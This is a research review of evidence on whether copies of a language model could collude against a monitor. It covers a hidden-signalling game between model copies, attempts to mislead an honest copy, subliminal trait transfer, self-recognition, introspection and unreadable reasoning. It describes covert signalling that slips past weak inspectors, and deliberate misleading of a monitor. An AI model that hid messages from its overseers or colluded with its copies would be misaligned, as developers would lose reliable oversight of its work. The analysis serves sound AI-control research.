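Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, does by far the best when the sender has to be discreet. Its filtered score corresponds to success on 275 of the 300 pairs, compared with 116 for gpt-oss-120b and 14 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The high scores under "freedom" are less impressive, because many senders just announced the answer. More surprisingly, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed on 31% of the pairs even when nothing stopped the sender from naming the target, so concealment can't be its only difficulty.

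That model is also the only one in the table that is close to small, so all of this game's evidence about small open models comes from it. Its name indicates 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. An academic group could run it, though training it would be harder.

Open models in general do better, but Shirnin and Kudelya seem to have miscounted them. They write that gpt-oss-120b beat three of the "five proprietary models" after filtering, a count that must include both DeepSeek models. Yet they cite the DeepSeek V4 technical report from a model repository on Hugging Face, where developers publish downloadable weights. If the DeepSeek weights are open, only three of the seven models are closed, and gpt-oss-120b beat just one of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus, by six word pairs out of 300.

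Filtering by the inspector's verdicts removed only 5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's constrained successes, but 28% of gpt-oss-120b's and 46% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's. The latter two models therefore often got the message across by breaking the rule against obvious markers.

The type of word made little difference for most models. After filtering, gpt-oss-120b was the exception, scoring 50% on concrete pairs, 35% on near-synonyms and 31% on abstract pairs. Before filtering, its scores were much closer, at 58%, 52% and 51%. It seems to have given the answer away more often on near-synonyms and abstract pairs, but Shirnin and Kudelya leave the reason open.

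### What a score below 25% means

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's constrained score of 8.67% is well below chance, although Shirnin and Kudelya describe it as near chance. A receiver that guesses by coin toss has a 50% chance of being right each time, and so a 25% chance of being right twice, which is the score Shirnin and Kudelya give for random chance. That receiver would succeed on about 75 of the 300 pairs. The model succeeded on only 26, which suggests it was not guessing at random.

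A receiver can score below 25% by having a fixed preference. If it always picks the first description, it is right when the first word is the target and wrong when the second is, so it never succeeds on a pair. More generally, if it ignores the descriptions and picks the first one with probability *p*, its score is

p × (1 − p).

This score is at most 25%, when *p* is one half. A score of 8.67% would fit a receiver that chose the same position about 90% of the time. A sender that failed to finish its descriptions would also lower the score, and the published totals don't separate the two causes.

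Some messages can get through even when the score is low. Suppose a receiver reads the signal correctly in 20% of trials and otherwise picks the first description. It is always right when the first word is the target, but when the second word is the target, it is right only if it reads the signal. It is therefore right in both passes 20% of the time, which gives it a score below the supposed chance level. If it instead guessed at random whenever it missed the signal, it would be right 60% of the time in each pass and score 36%.

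The two receivers read the signal equally often but get different double-pass scores, so the score also depends on how a receiver chooses when it misses the signal. For gpt-oss-120b, the filtered score of 38.67% would mean that the receiver read about 39% of the signals if it otherwise chose a fixed position, or about 24% if it otherwise guessed at random. The single-pass scores, broken down by the target's position, would show which is closer.

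### Running out of room

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 98.33% when it could write freely, the second-best result in the table, but its score fell to 24% when it had to be discreet. The lower score looks like random guessing, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

Each sender had 2,500 tokens for its whole output, including any reasoning before the descriptions. Shirnin and Kudelya set the limit to control costs, and they counted a trial as a failure if the sender ran out before finishing. When they read DeepSeek V4 Pro's outputs, they found that it often kept revising its plan for hiding the signal until it had no tokens left. Gemini 3 Flash did this occasionally, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

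They don't report how many trials ended this way, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's 72 successes are hard to interpret. If it finished both sets of descriptions for all 300 pairs, it coordinated on 24% of them. If it finished both for only 100, it coordinated on 72% of those, which would put it ahead of every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming the others finished theirs.

Shirnin and Kudelya cite the small gap between the model's constrained and filtered scores as support for their explanation. But the gap shows only that the inspector rarely objected to a successful trial. It would be just as small if the sender had finished every description and written signals its copy couldn't read.

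The limit also makes it hard to compare models by size. The larger Gemini and Qwen models beat the smaller ones from the same family, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek V4 Flash, possibly only because it spent longer thinking. An author working on a real program might have far more than 2,500 tokens, so a model that failed here for lack of room might succeed there.

### Hidden from whom?

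The filtered score depends on a weak inspector. Shirnin and Kudelya chose a lightweight model so that it would catch only what a casual reader would notice. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found that it had followed its instructions. This shows that the inspector was good at finding obvious markers, but not that the signals it passed were well hidden. Shirnin and Kudelya warn against treating the filtered score as a definitive measure of concealed coordination, and acknowledge that a reader might reasonably call some of the signals explicit.

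In Cachin's terms, D must be large if an inspector catches most of the messages and rarely raises a false alarm. But when a weak inspector misses most of them, we learn almost nothing about D, because D might be small or the inspector might just be bad at spotting messages. A better test would use an inspector that knew how the game worked, or another copy of the model under test.

The receiver's prompt stated that a previous conversation had deliberately encoded something in the descriptions. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the target in both passes on 96.33% of the pairs. A developer with access to the same model could use the same prompt and read the signals just as well. But the developer would also have to work out whether there was a signal at all, because the prompt requires an answer either way. That would mean comparing the answers with those for ordinary text.

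The sender's plan was even easier to find. The sender was told to explain its approach before writing the descriptions, and neither the inspector nor the receiver saw this explanation. A developer who read the model's full output would often have found the scheme in plain English. So the game tests whether a model can hide a message in its finished text, but not whether it can also keep the plan out of its reasoning.

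The game also lacks a condition in which the sender learns the target but doesn't try to signal it. A sender that knows which of two words matters may unintentionally treat that word differently, and a copy may pick up on the difference. Shirnin and Kudelya describe successful trials in which the receiver's explanation had little to do with the sender's plan, and they suggest that the receiver may have responded to something the sender did not plan. For a developer worried about collusion, an accidental signal could be as damaging as a deliberate one, but it wouldn't show that the model had designed a signal.

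Both players in this game were told that they were playing. A monitor reviewing a computer program would have to consider that the program might contain a message, work out how to read it, and decide to act on it, all without being prompted to. Shirnin and Kudelya say that their results are not evidence that this would happen in ordinary use. They tested only English, with one set of prompts and with the models' randomness set to its minimum, and other prompts might have produced higher or lower scores.

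The copies would also have to repeat an unreliable signal, which would give an observer more chances to detect it. If the two passes were independent and equally difficult, a filtered score of 38.67% would mean that the receiver was right about 62% of the time. To convey one bit with 95% reliability, the sender would have to repeat it about 45 times and let the receiver take the majority answer. If each repetition added 0.1 bits to D, the total would be 4.5 bits and the floor on missed detections would fall to about 4%. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured D for these signals. Gemini 3.1 Pro signals reliably enough that it would usually need only one attempt.

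### Misleading an honest copy

An author might also try to deceive a monitor that is doing its job. Shirnin and Kudelya tested this with three models and 30 word pairs. They told the sender to steer the receiver toward the wrong word, while the receiver still tried to find the right one.

When it had to be discreet, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled its copy in both passes on all 30 pairs. Qwen 3.6 Plus did so on 12 pairs after filtering and gpt-oss-120b on seven, about as many as expected by chance. When Gemini was free to write anything, it succeeded on only 23 pairs. Shirnin and Kudelya report that it no longer consistently used the open markers it had relied on in the ordinary game.

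The receiver and the sender wanted different things, so this isn't collusion. But it does show that a receiver willing to follow its copy's signals can be misled by them, as Simmons's prisoners could be by the warden's forgeries. It is limited evidence about real reviews, because this receiver had only the descriptions, while a monitor can run the program it is reviewing and see whether it works.

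### Signals between different models

If copies can read each other's signals because they share weights, a model from another family should read those signals less accurately. Shirnin and Kudelya tested this with the same three models and 30 word pairs. The senders still wrote as if for a copy of themselves. The table gives the filtered scores, rounded to whole percentages.

| Receiver | Gemini 3.1 Pro sends | gpt-oss-120b sends | Qwen 3.6 Plus sends |
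|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 83% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53% | 67% | 100% |

The choice of word pairs guaranteed the large advantage that copies appear to have. Shirnin and Kudelya selected the 30 pairs because all three models had already succeeded on them when playing with their own copies, and they acknowledge that the copies' 100% scores follow from this selection. They chose the pairs this way so that a failure between different models could not be blamed on a word pair that was too hard.

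The selection removes one problem but biases the comparison in favor of copies. Suppose each combination of sender and receiver, copies or not, succeeded on its own random 40% of word pairs. If a researcher then kept only the word pairs on which the copies had succeeded, the copies would score 100% and the others about 40%, even though copies had no real advantage.

Scores from the full set of 300 pairs can't be fairly compared with scores from the selected pairs, which may be unusually easy. gpt-oss-120b scored 38.67% with its own copy on the full set and 83% with Gemini on the selected pairs, but this doesn't mean it communicates better with Gemini. A fair test would run all nine combinations on pairs chosen without regard to whether any model had succeeded on them before. Until someone does this, the table can't show how much of an advantage identical weights provide.

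The scores between different models are more useful compared with each other. Each combination played only 30 pairs, so one pair changes a score by more than three points. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro read both of the other models' signals better than they read each other's. It averaged 72% as a receiver, against 60% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 55% for gpt-oss-120b. Shirnin and Kudelya call Qwen the weakest receiver, which is true for Gemini's signals but not on average. Signals from gpt-oss-120b were the easiest for other models to read, although it had scored far below Gemini when each played with its own copy.

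All six combinations scored above 25%, even though no sender was writing for a different model. At least on these pairs, models other than the sender's copies could also understand the signals. This helps a developer who wants an outside model to look for them, but a message might still get through if a monitor from another company replaced the copy.

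## What do copies of one model share that different models do not?

Identical weights might give copies three advantages, although models with different weights can sometimes read each other's signals too. Copies tend to respond to the same text in the same way. A model may also recognise text that it wrote, and it may predict its own behaviour, and therefore its copy's, better than a different model could.

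Shared tendencies, self-recognition and self-prediction could all affect a monitor that only reads. Shared tendencies would lead it to overlook the same faults as the author, even without collusion. A monitor that recognised the author as its copy could deliberately judge it leniently. A monitor that could predict its own behaviour could work out what it would have written to send a message.

But the monitor doesn't share the author's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. These depend on the weights and all the text so far, so a copy would compute the same activations only if it received the same text, and a monitor usually starts with different instructions.

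### A preference passed on through numbers

The most striking evidence that shared weights matter comes from subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work on small open models. Their procedure has five steps:

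1. They give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction, that it loves a certain animal. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and collect 30,000 answers.
3. They filter the answers, removing anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000.
4. They fine-tune a student on these answers, which means training an existing model further. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
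5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A control student is trained the same way, but on numbers from a model without the system prompt. If the first student names the teacher's preferred animal more often than the control does, the numbers have transmitted the preference.

The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested preferences for actors and politicians. The Qwen student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less effectively than numbers.

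The effect was uneven even in Qwen. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control did. The training also reduced the share of Qwen's answers about animals that were valid from about 99% to only about half. Van der Weijden and colleagues don't know why Ministral was so resistant, but suspect that its earlier training or the details of the fine-tuning may explain it.

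### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In a tiny model with two weights, A and B, the preference for owls might depend on A + B. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises each weight by 1. If the teacher's answers about numbers depend on A + 2B, they shift by 3. The student is then trained to match that shift. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the answer, so A rises by 0.6 and B by 1.2. The student's preference for owls rises by 1.8, nearly as much as the teacher's 2, although the student was trained only on numbers.

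The same argument works for a large model if the changes are small. Let δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the output on an unrelated task responds to each weight. The teacher's output shifts by about Jδ. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one small training step to reduce its squared error changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

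δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher. If δ was a small training step toward owls, the student's step also moves it toward owls or, at worst, leaves its preference unchanged. This isn't guaranteed if the student starts from different weights, because its A and B may have different functions from the teacher's, and most of the gap between their answers will be unrelated to owls.

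Some later work took this to mean that the effect requires a shared start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a student can trace the odd numbers back to the right preference only if it has the same internal structures as the teacher. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. In the best setup, its accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers reached 9.5%, no real improvement on its control's 9.3%.

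*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't necessary. The experiments varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small models with public training histories, mainly 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia. In the table below, a student succeeds if it gives the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student does. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among the successful students.

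| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different family | 14% | 2.5 |

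Every row has more successes than chance would produce, so some of the preference passes even between unrelated models. But the typical rise was more than ten times as large when teacher and student came from the same model. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student became worse at modelling ordinary language.

The advantage of a shared start was much less consistent when Tang and colleagues gave the student more information. In this version, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. The teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher built on the student's own model. A monitor doesn't receive these probabilities when it reads a finished program.

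### Learning from text and reading it

In subliminal learning, the student trains on the teacher's text, which changes its weights over thousands of examples. A monitor reads one piece of work with its weights fixed and gives a verdict. The experiments therefore do not show that a model can signal to its monitor. None of them tests whether a model that only reads the numbers would start to prefer owls, or could say which animal the teacher preferred.

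The amount of text matters too. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell the biased teacher's sequences from the control's. Its AUC was 0.53, meaning that it would correctly rank a pair with one sequence of each kind 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that the two sets can't be meaningfully separated.

That is true of single sequences, but a slight difference can add up over many. Suppose the extra 0.03 is real, the sequences are independent, and the probe's scores follow two bell curves of the same width. Averaging the scores of 100 sequences would then raise the AUC to about 0.77, and averaging 1,000 would raise it to about 0.99. The student trains on 10,000 sequences, so it can learn from a pattern that a reader of one sequence would almost certainly miss.

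In some models the pattern is fairly simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect, which means the number frequencies carried much of the preference. In OLMo models with a billion parameters they kept only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, which suggests that the order mattered more there.

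Subliminal learning would also be an inaccurate way to send a message. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each teaching a student that started from the same weights. They measured how much the training raised the probability of the teacher's trait and of 29 alternatives, and in 75.3% of the tests at least one alternative gained more than the teacher's trait. That alternative was often related to the trait, so a teacher told to prefer emerald might raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

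A monitor that is an exact copy of the author already has the author's hidden aims, so it doesn't need to acquire them through subliminal learning. Subliminal learning matters more if a developer trains a separate monitor on an untrusted model's text, such as old reviews or sample programs. Like the student model, that monitor could pick up a trait from text that looked clean, especially if it started from the same weights as the untrusted model.

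### Can a model recognise its own writing?

A monitor could be lenient toward a copy of itself only if it knew or suspected that the copy had written the work. Studies disagree on whether models can recognise their own writing, and much of the disagreement comes from how the models are asked.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, could distinguish its own text from one by a human or a comparable model when shown both. But St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that its performance fell when the texts were the same length. Some of its success may have come from using length as a cue, since its answers tend to be longer or shorter than other models' answers.

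*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports widespread failure among ten much larger models to recognise their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, and judged whether it had written each one. A model could score 90% by always answering no, since nine in ten texts came from other models. The average score was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

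A model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own texts. Suppose a model labels 40% of its own texts as its own, but only 15% of other texts. It would be right 80.5% of the time, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed texts and false positives, would be 29%. Bai and colleagues report F1 scores below 30% for all ten models, so their averages don't rule out weak recognition of this kind.

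In their other test, whose results are harder to explain away, the models were given the names of all ten models and asked which had written each text. They were right about 10–11% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves, depending on the length of the texts. On the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with these families. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning ruled out GPT-5 on the mistaken premise that it had not yet been released.

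That kind of mistake is about a model's own name, and a monitor might not need a name to detect that a text resembles what it would have written. GPT-5 also tended to answer no when it was uncertain. These tests therefore measure both how readily a model claims a text and how well it recognises its own.

### How the question changes the answer

St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and computer code. They sometimes showed a model two texts and asked which one it had written, and sometimes showed it a single text and asked whether it had written it. Accuracy was usually higher with two texts, which makes sense because the model can compare them. A model could do well on one kind of text and badly on another.

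Models often claimed whichever text seemed better as their own. When asked which text was of higher quality, with no mention of authorship, they gave answers that closely matched their answers about authorship. A strong model compared with a weak one can therefore appear to recognise its own writing when it is only choosing the better text. For the same reason, a weak model claims the stronger model's work.

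Llama 3.1 8B scored well below chance at recognizing its own writing on several kinds of text because most of its rivals wrote better answers. St. Amand and colleagues adjusted for this using Arena scores, which rank models by people's votes on their answers. They estimated that, against an equally strong rival, Llama would pick its own text 64% of the time and correctly judge whether a single text was its own 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

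The 64% is less certain than it looks, because none of the study's rivals with an Arena score matched Llama in strength. The closest scored 82 Arena points higher. The adjustment assumes that, for every model, accuracy in this format changes by about 15 percentage points per 100 Arena points, so it must have added at least 12 percentage points to Llama's average. If the relationship is different for small models, the estimate could be far off.

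The results for single texts are weaker but more relevant to a monitor, which usually reviews one piece of work with nothing to compare it to. The average estimate across models was 54% when the text appeared in the user's message and 52% when it appeared as if the model had written it earlier in the same conversation. None of the 12 models in the second comparison was more than five percentage points from chance.

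Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, also found poor results on single texts. Three open models with about 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, had averages between 39% and 49%. Yet the models' activations differed clearly between their own texts and texts written by people or other models. Using this difference to correct the answers raised the averages to between 66% and 88%.

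Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a model's hidden ability to recognise its own writing. It could also arise because models process different styles differently and the correction relied on labelled examples of each style. A model that had written none of the texts might then separate them just as well. To show that shared weights made the difference, they would have needed to repeat this with another model's activations.

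Models can also learn the skill from few examples. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on sets of about 80 examples. All three generally improved, including on kinds of questions they had not trained on. When they then judged answers from many models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen tended to rank their own higher than before, while Llama usually ranked its own lower.

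The two larger models could also learn to claim writing that wasn't theirs. After gpt-oss-20b was trained to treat Qwen's texts as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher. A model can therefore favour text that it mistakes for its own. A monitor that claimed all good writing as its own could be lenient toward any skilled author, including one that isn't a copy of it.

### Can a model predict what its copy would do?

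Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel but other people have to infer from your behaviour. If models had something similar, a monitor might have information about its copy that no other model could get from the same evidence.

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They fine-tuned one model to predict what it would do in imaginary situations, then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model did better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, treats this as a predictive advantage that doesn't show how the model makes its predictions. The model might examine its own processing, or it might just run through the situation and report its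 answer.

The difference hardly matters for collusion, because a monitor can predict which convention its copy would choose by answering the same question itself. This works only to the extent that the copy would give the same answer despite having different instructions. Binder and colleagues also trained their models specifically to make such predictions.

Some evidence also comes from models without that training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to explain their answers and gave the explanations to a model from another family, which tried to predict what the first model would do. A model's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some models' access to their own reasoning could partly explain this, but the effect also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't reason before answering.

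The advantage disappears on other questions. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's own judgements matched its probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that this failure involved some smaller models.

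In another test, a model wrote a sentence and then reported its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the answers follow the style of the sentence and not the actual setting. A wild sentence leads the model to report a high temperature, whatever the setting was. The model is sometimes correct, but this needn't reflect knowledge of its internal state, since another model reading the sentence has the same clue.

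*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested introspection more directly by changing the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. For example, Lindsey added the activation pattern associated with text in capital letters, then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the added concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Other models did worse, and Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

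Even reliable introspection of this sort wouldn't tell a monitor what its copy had been doing. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word in the model's answer, and the model called it an accident. When he first added the matching concept to the model's activations, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. It was apparently checking the word against its own earlier activations. A monitor in a new conversation can't make that check, because those activations belong to the run of the copy that wrote the answer.

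### Telling a model that it faces itself

A developer might simply tell the monitor that it is reviewing a copy of itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of such a statement with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points and decide how many to put in a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally. A player who contributes *C* points when the two contribute *T* in total ends the round with

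(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it scores highest by keeping everything, whatever the other player does. But each player gets 16 points if both contribute everything and only 10 if both keep everything. A selfish player certain that its partner will make the same choice should therefore contribute everything.

In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. In the first study, this changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Apart from Llama, models told to put their own payoff first generally contributed more when they thought they were playing themselves, as expected from the reasoning about matching choices. Models told to put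 the common good first generally contributed less, and that reasoning can't explain why.

The second study reworded the instructions, stopped asking for the models' reasoning and no longer reminded them each round whom they were facing. The largest change in average contributions fell to about 1.3 points. Long and Teplica describe the effect as persisting in a slightly weaker form, but in their averages its direction reversed in 14 of 36 combinations of model and instructions. Some of these differences were not statistically significant.

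Only the third study used real copies, with four runs of the same model playing together. Since the players were copies whether or not Long and Teplica told them so, any difference came from the statement and not from the shared weights. When told that it was playing itself, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more if it was also told to favour the common good. GPT-4o showed no significant change, and Llama 4 contributed less if it was also told to be selfish. All four models were large, so the results don't show how a small model would respond to being told that it was reviewing its own copy.

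## Can a small model reason without showing the reasoning in its text?

Sending a monitor one bit takes little planning, but more elaborate collusion would need a plan that the developer can't read. A model's reasoning can be unreadable in four ways, which differ in the role of the written text.

Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them. If it writes only "80", it did the work in its internal activations. If it writes a row of dots and then "80", it may have used the dots for extra computation, although the dots themselves mean nothing. If the question hints that the answer is 80, and the model copies the hint but writes out a calculation anyway, its explanation misreports its reasoning. The model could also use encoded reasoning, writing a few sentences about something else with words chosen to record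 the 74 and the 6, so that it can read them back and add them.

Only encoded reasoning can be steganographic, because only its words contain a hidden message. When a model writes dots instead of reasoning, nobody can decode them, because the calculation is in the activations. A false explanation conceals how the model reached its answer, but its words don't contain the real reasoning either. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) adds that the words must be load-bearing, meaning that the model uses them to solve the task.

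Models often misreport their reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites tests in which reasoning models used a hint in the question but often mentioned it less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some settings. This is weak evidence that a model could carry out a plan without showing it in its text, because copying a hint takes hardly any reasoning.

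### Changing the words to see whether they matter

A developer can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by changing that text before the model answers, for example by replacing it with a row of dots. If the model does just as well with the dots, it didn't need the written reasoning.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on open reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers let each model finish reasoning about a mathematics problem, edited the reasoning, and made the model answer immediately. On the MATH-500 problem set, replacing the reasoning with filler cut accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling individual tokens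 lowered it as much as removing them.

The models needed their written reasoning, but sometimes only to copy an answer already stated in it. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the AIME problems, the model got 33.3% of them right, and that half already stated the answer to 38.3% of them. Copying would also explain why the order of the sentences hardly mattered. To find out whether an earlier step contributed to the answer, a tester has to change that step while the model is still reasoning and see whether the later steps change accordingly.

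A model can need its written reasoning to reach the right answer even when that reasoning is ordinary working in plain English with nothing hidden in it. To look for hidden content, a tester can reword the reasoning while preserving its plain meaning. If accuracy holds up, the plain meaning was enough. A drop in accuracy may mean that something in the original wording mattered, but the rewording could also have introduced a mistake or a style that the model handles badly.

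### What models can solve without written steps

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares direct answers with step-by-step answers in three open models. The models could write at most 32 tokens for a direct answer, or 64 on the MATH problems, and 2,048 for a step-by-step answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems; MATH, which is harder; and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each score comes from 800 questions.

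| Model | GSM8K: direct | GSM8K: with steps | MATH: direct | MATH: with steps | MMLU: direct | MMLU: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 13.8 | 73.6 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 23.1 | 91.1 | 16.8 | 84.3 | 74.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 39.9 | 93.8 | 31.9 | 87.3 | 82.0 | 84.4 |

When the models answered directly, they lost little accuracy on MMLU, where most questions are factual, but they lost most of their accuracy on the mathematics problems. Kurtulush concedes that the models may have seen some of the MMLU questions in training.

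Removing written working reduced accuracy more on problems that needed more steps. Without it, the larger Qwen model correctly answered about 54% of GSM8K problems that needed up to three steps, 18% of those that needed four to six, and 7% of those that needed seven or more, though the last figure is one correct answer out of 14. With written working, it scored above 91% in every group. Memory of the original problems can't account for much of this. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers, the model's score without written working fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, but the gap between answering with and without working remained.

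The direct scores may slightly overstate what the models can do without showing their reasoning, because even 32 tokens leave room for a little written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning doesn't always help. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on programming problems from 74.4% to 45.7%, and it seems to have made small Llama models worse at agreeing with their copies.

Some models of this size fail at two-step reasoning. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on a simple puzzle. Three statements gave people's birth years, and three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. The models had to combine two statements to work out a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably beat that. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers,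 the standard design, reached about 50% when the prompt contained only the puzzle, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

These were base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and most had trained on about a fifteenth as much text as Llama 3.1 8B. Their failure therefore doesn't show that every model of their size would fail. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training, which could also make future small models better at reasoning without showing it in their text.

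### Why a plan is harder to hide than a choice

A model can store two facts and still fail to combine them. To give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, the network has to find "Chandigarh" before it can find the "h". Its layers run in a fixed order, so if it finds the city too late, too few layers remain to look up the letter. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models often retrieve the linking fact but do not use it in the higher layers. In one experiment that Brauer and colleagues cite, moving information from a later layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

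The same constraint applies to longer chains of steps. If a network has *L* layers and each dependent step takes *r* of them, then one forward pass has room for at most

L / r steps.

With L = 32 layers and r = 8 layers per step, the model can do up to four steps in one pass. It can attend to earlier words, but this doesn't add steps because each layer uses only the output of the layer below it. The model can take more steps by writing a result down, since the written result enters at the bottom layer and the next pass can build on it. Writing *T* tokens takes *T* passes, which allows up to T × L/r steps, or 400 steps for 100 tokens in this example.

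To measure the limit, He and colleagues trained small transformers to follow an object through a series of rotations and name which of 60 orientations it ended in. Without written steps, a two-layer network could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. A network can follow more rotations than it has layers because it can combine separate parts of the series at the same time. The models that wrote down every intermediate orientation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers erased what these models had written, accuracy fell to about 1.7%, the same as guessing.

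General-purpose models failed on much shorter series. He and colleagues described the same puzzle in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written steps, none got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. The eight-layer network had handled over a hundred, so the Qwen models can't have failed just because they had too few layers. They also did no better on versions of the puzzle that a shallow network can solve however long the series is. They apparently hadn't learned to do this calculation in one pass.

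Different training might therefore remove some of these failures. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a minimal change to the training data let small transformers combine facts in ways not covered in training, though they tended to use a shortcut instead of working step by step.

A monitor can approve its copy's work in a single step, much like answering an MMLU question. The copy writing the program might have to predict what the monitor will check, choose a change based on that prediction, and fit the rest of the program around it. Each decision depends on the one before, and the results on multi-step problems suggest that a small model would do this badly without writing out its reasoning.

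However, the author does write down the program. Each line gives it more forward passes and a record of what it has already decided, so it could develop a plan as it worked even if its chain of thought contained none. A reader might or might not be able to reconstruct the plan from the code. Tests that ask for a short answer can't settle this, and they probably underestimate what an author could do over a long piece of work.
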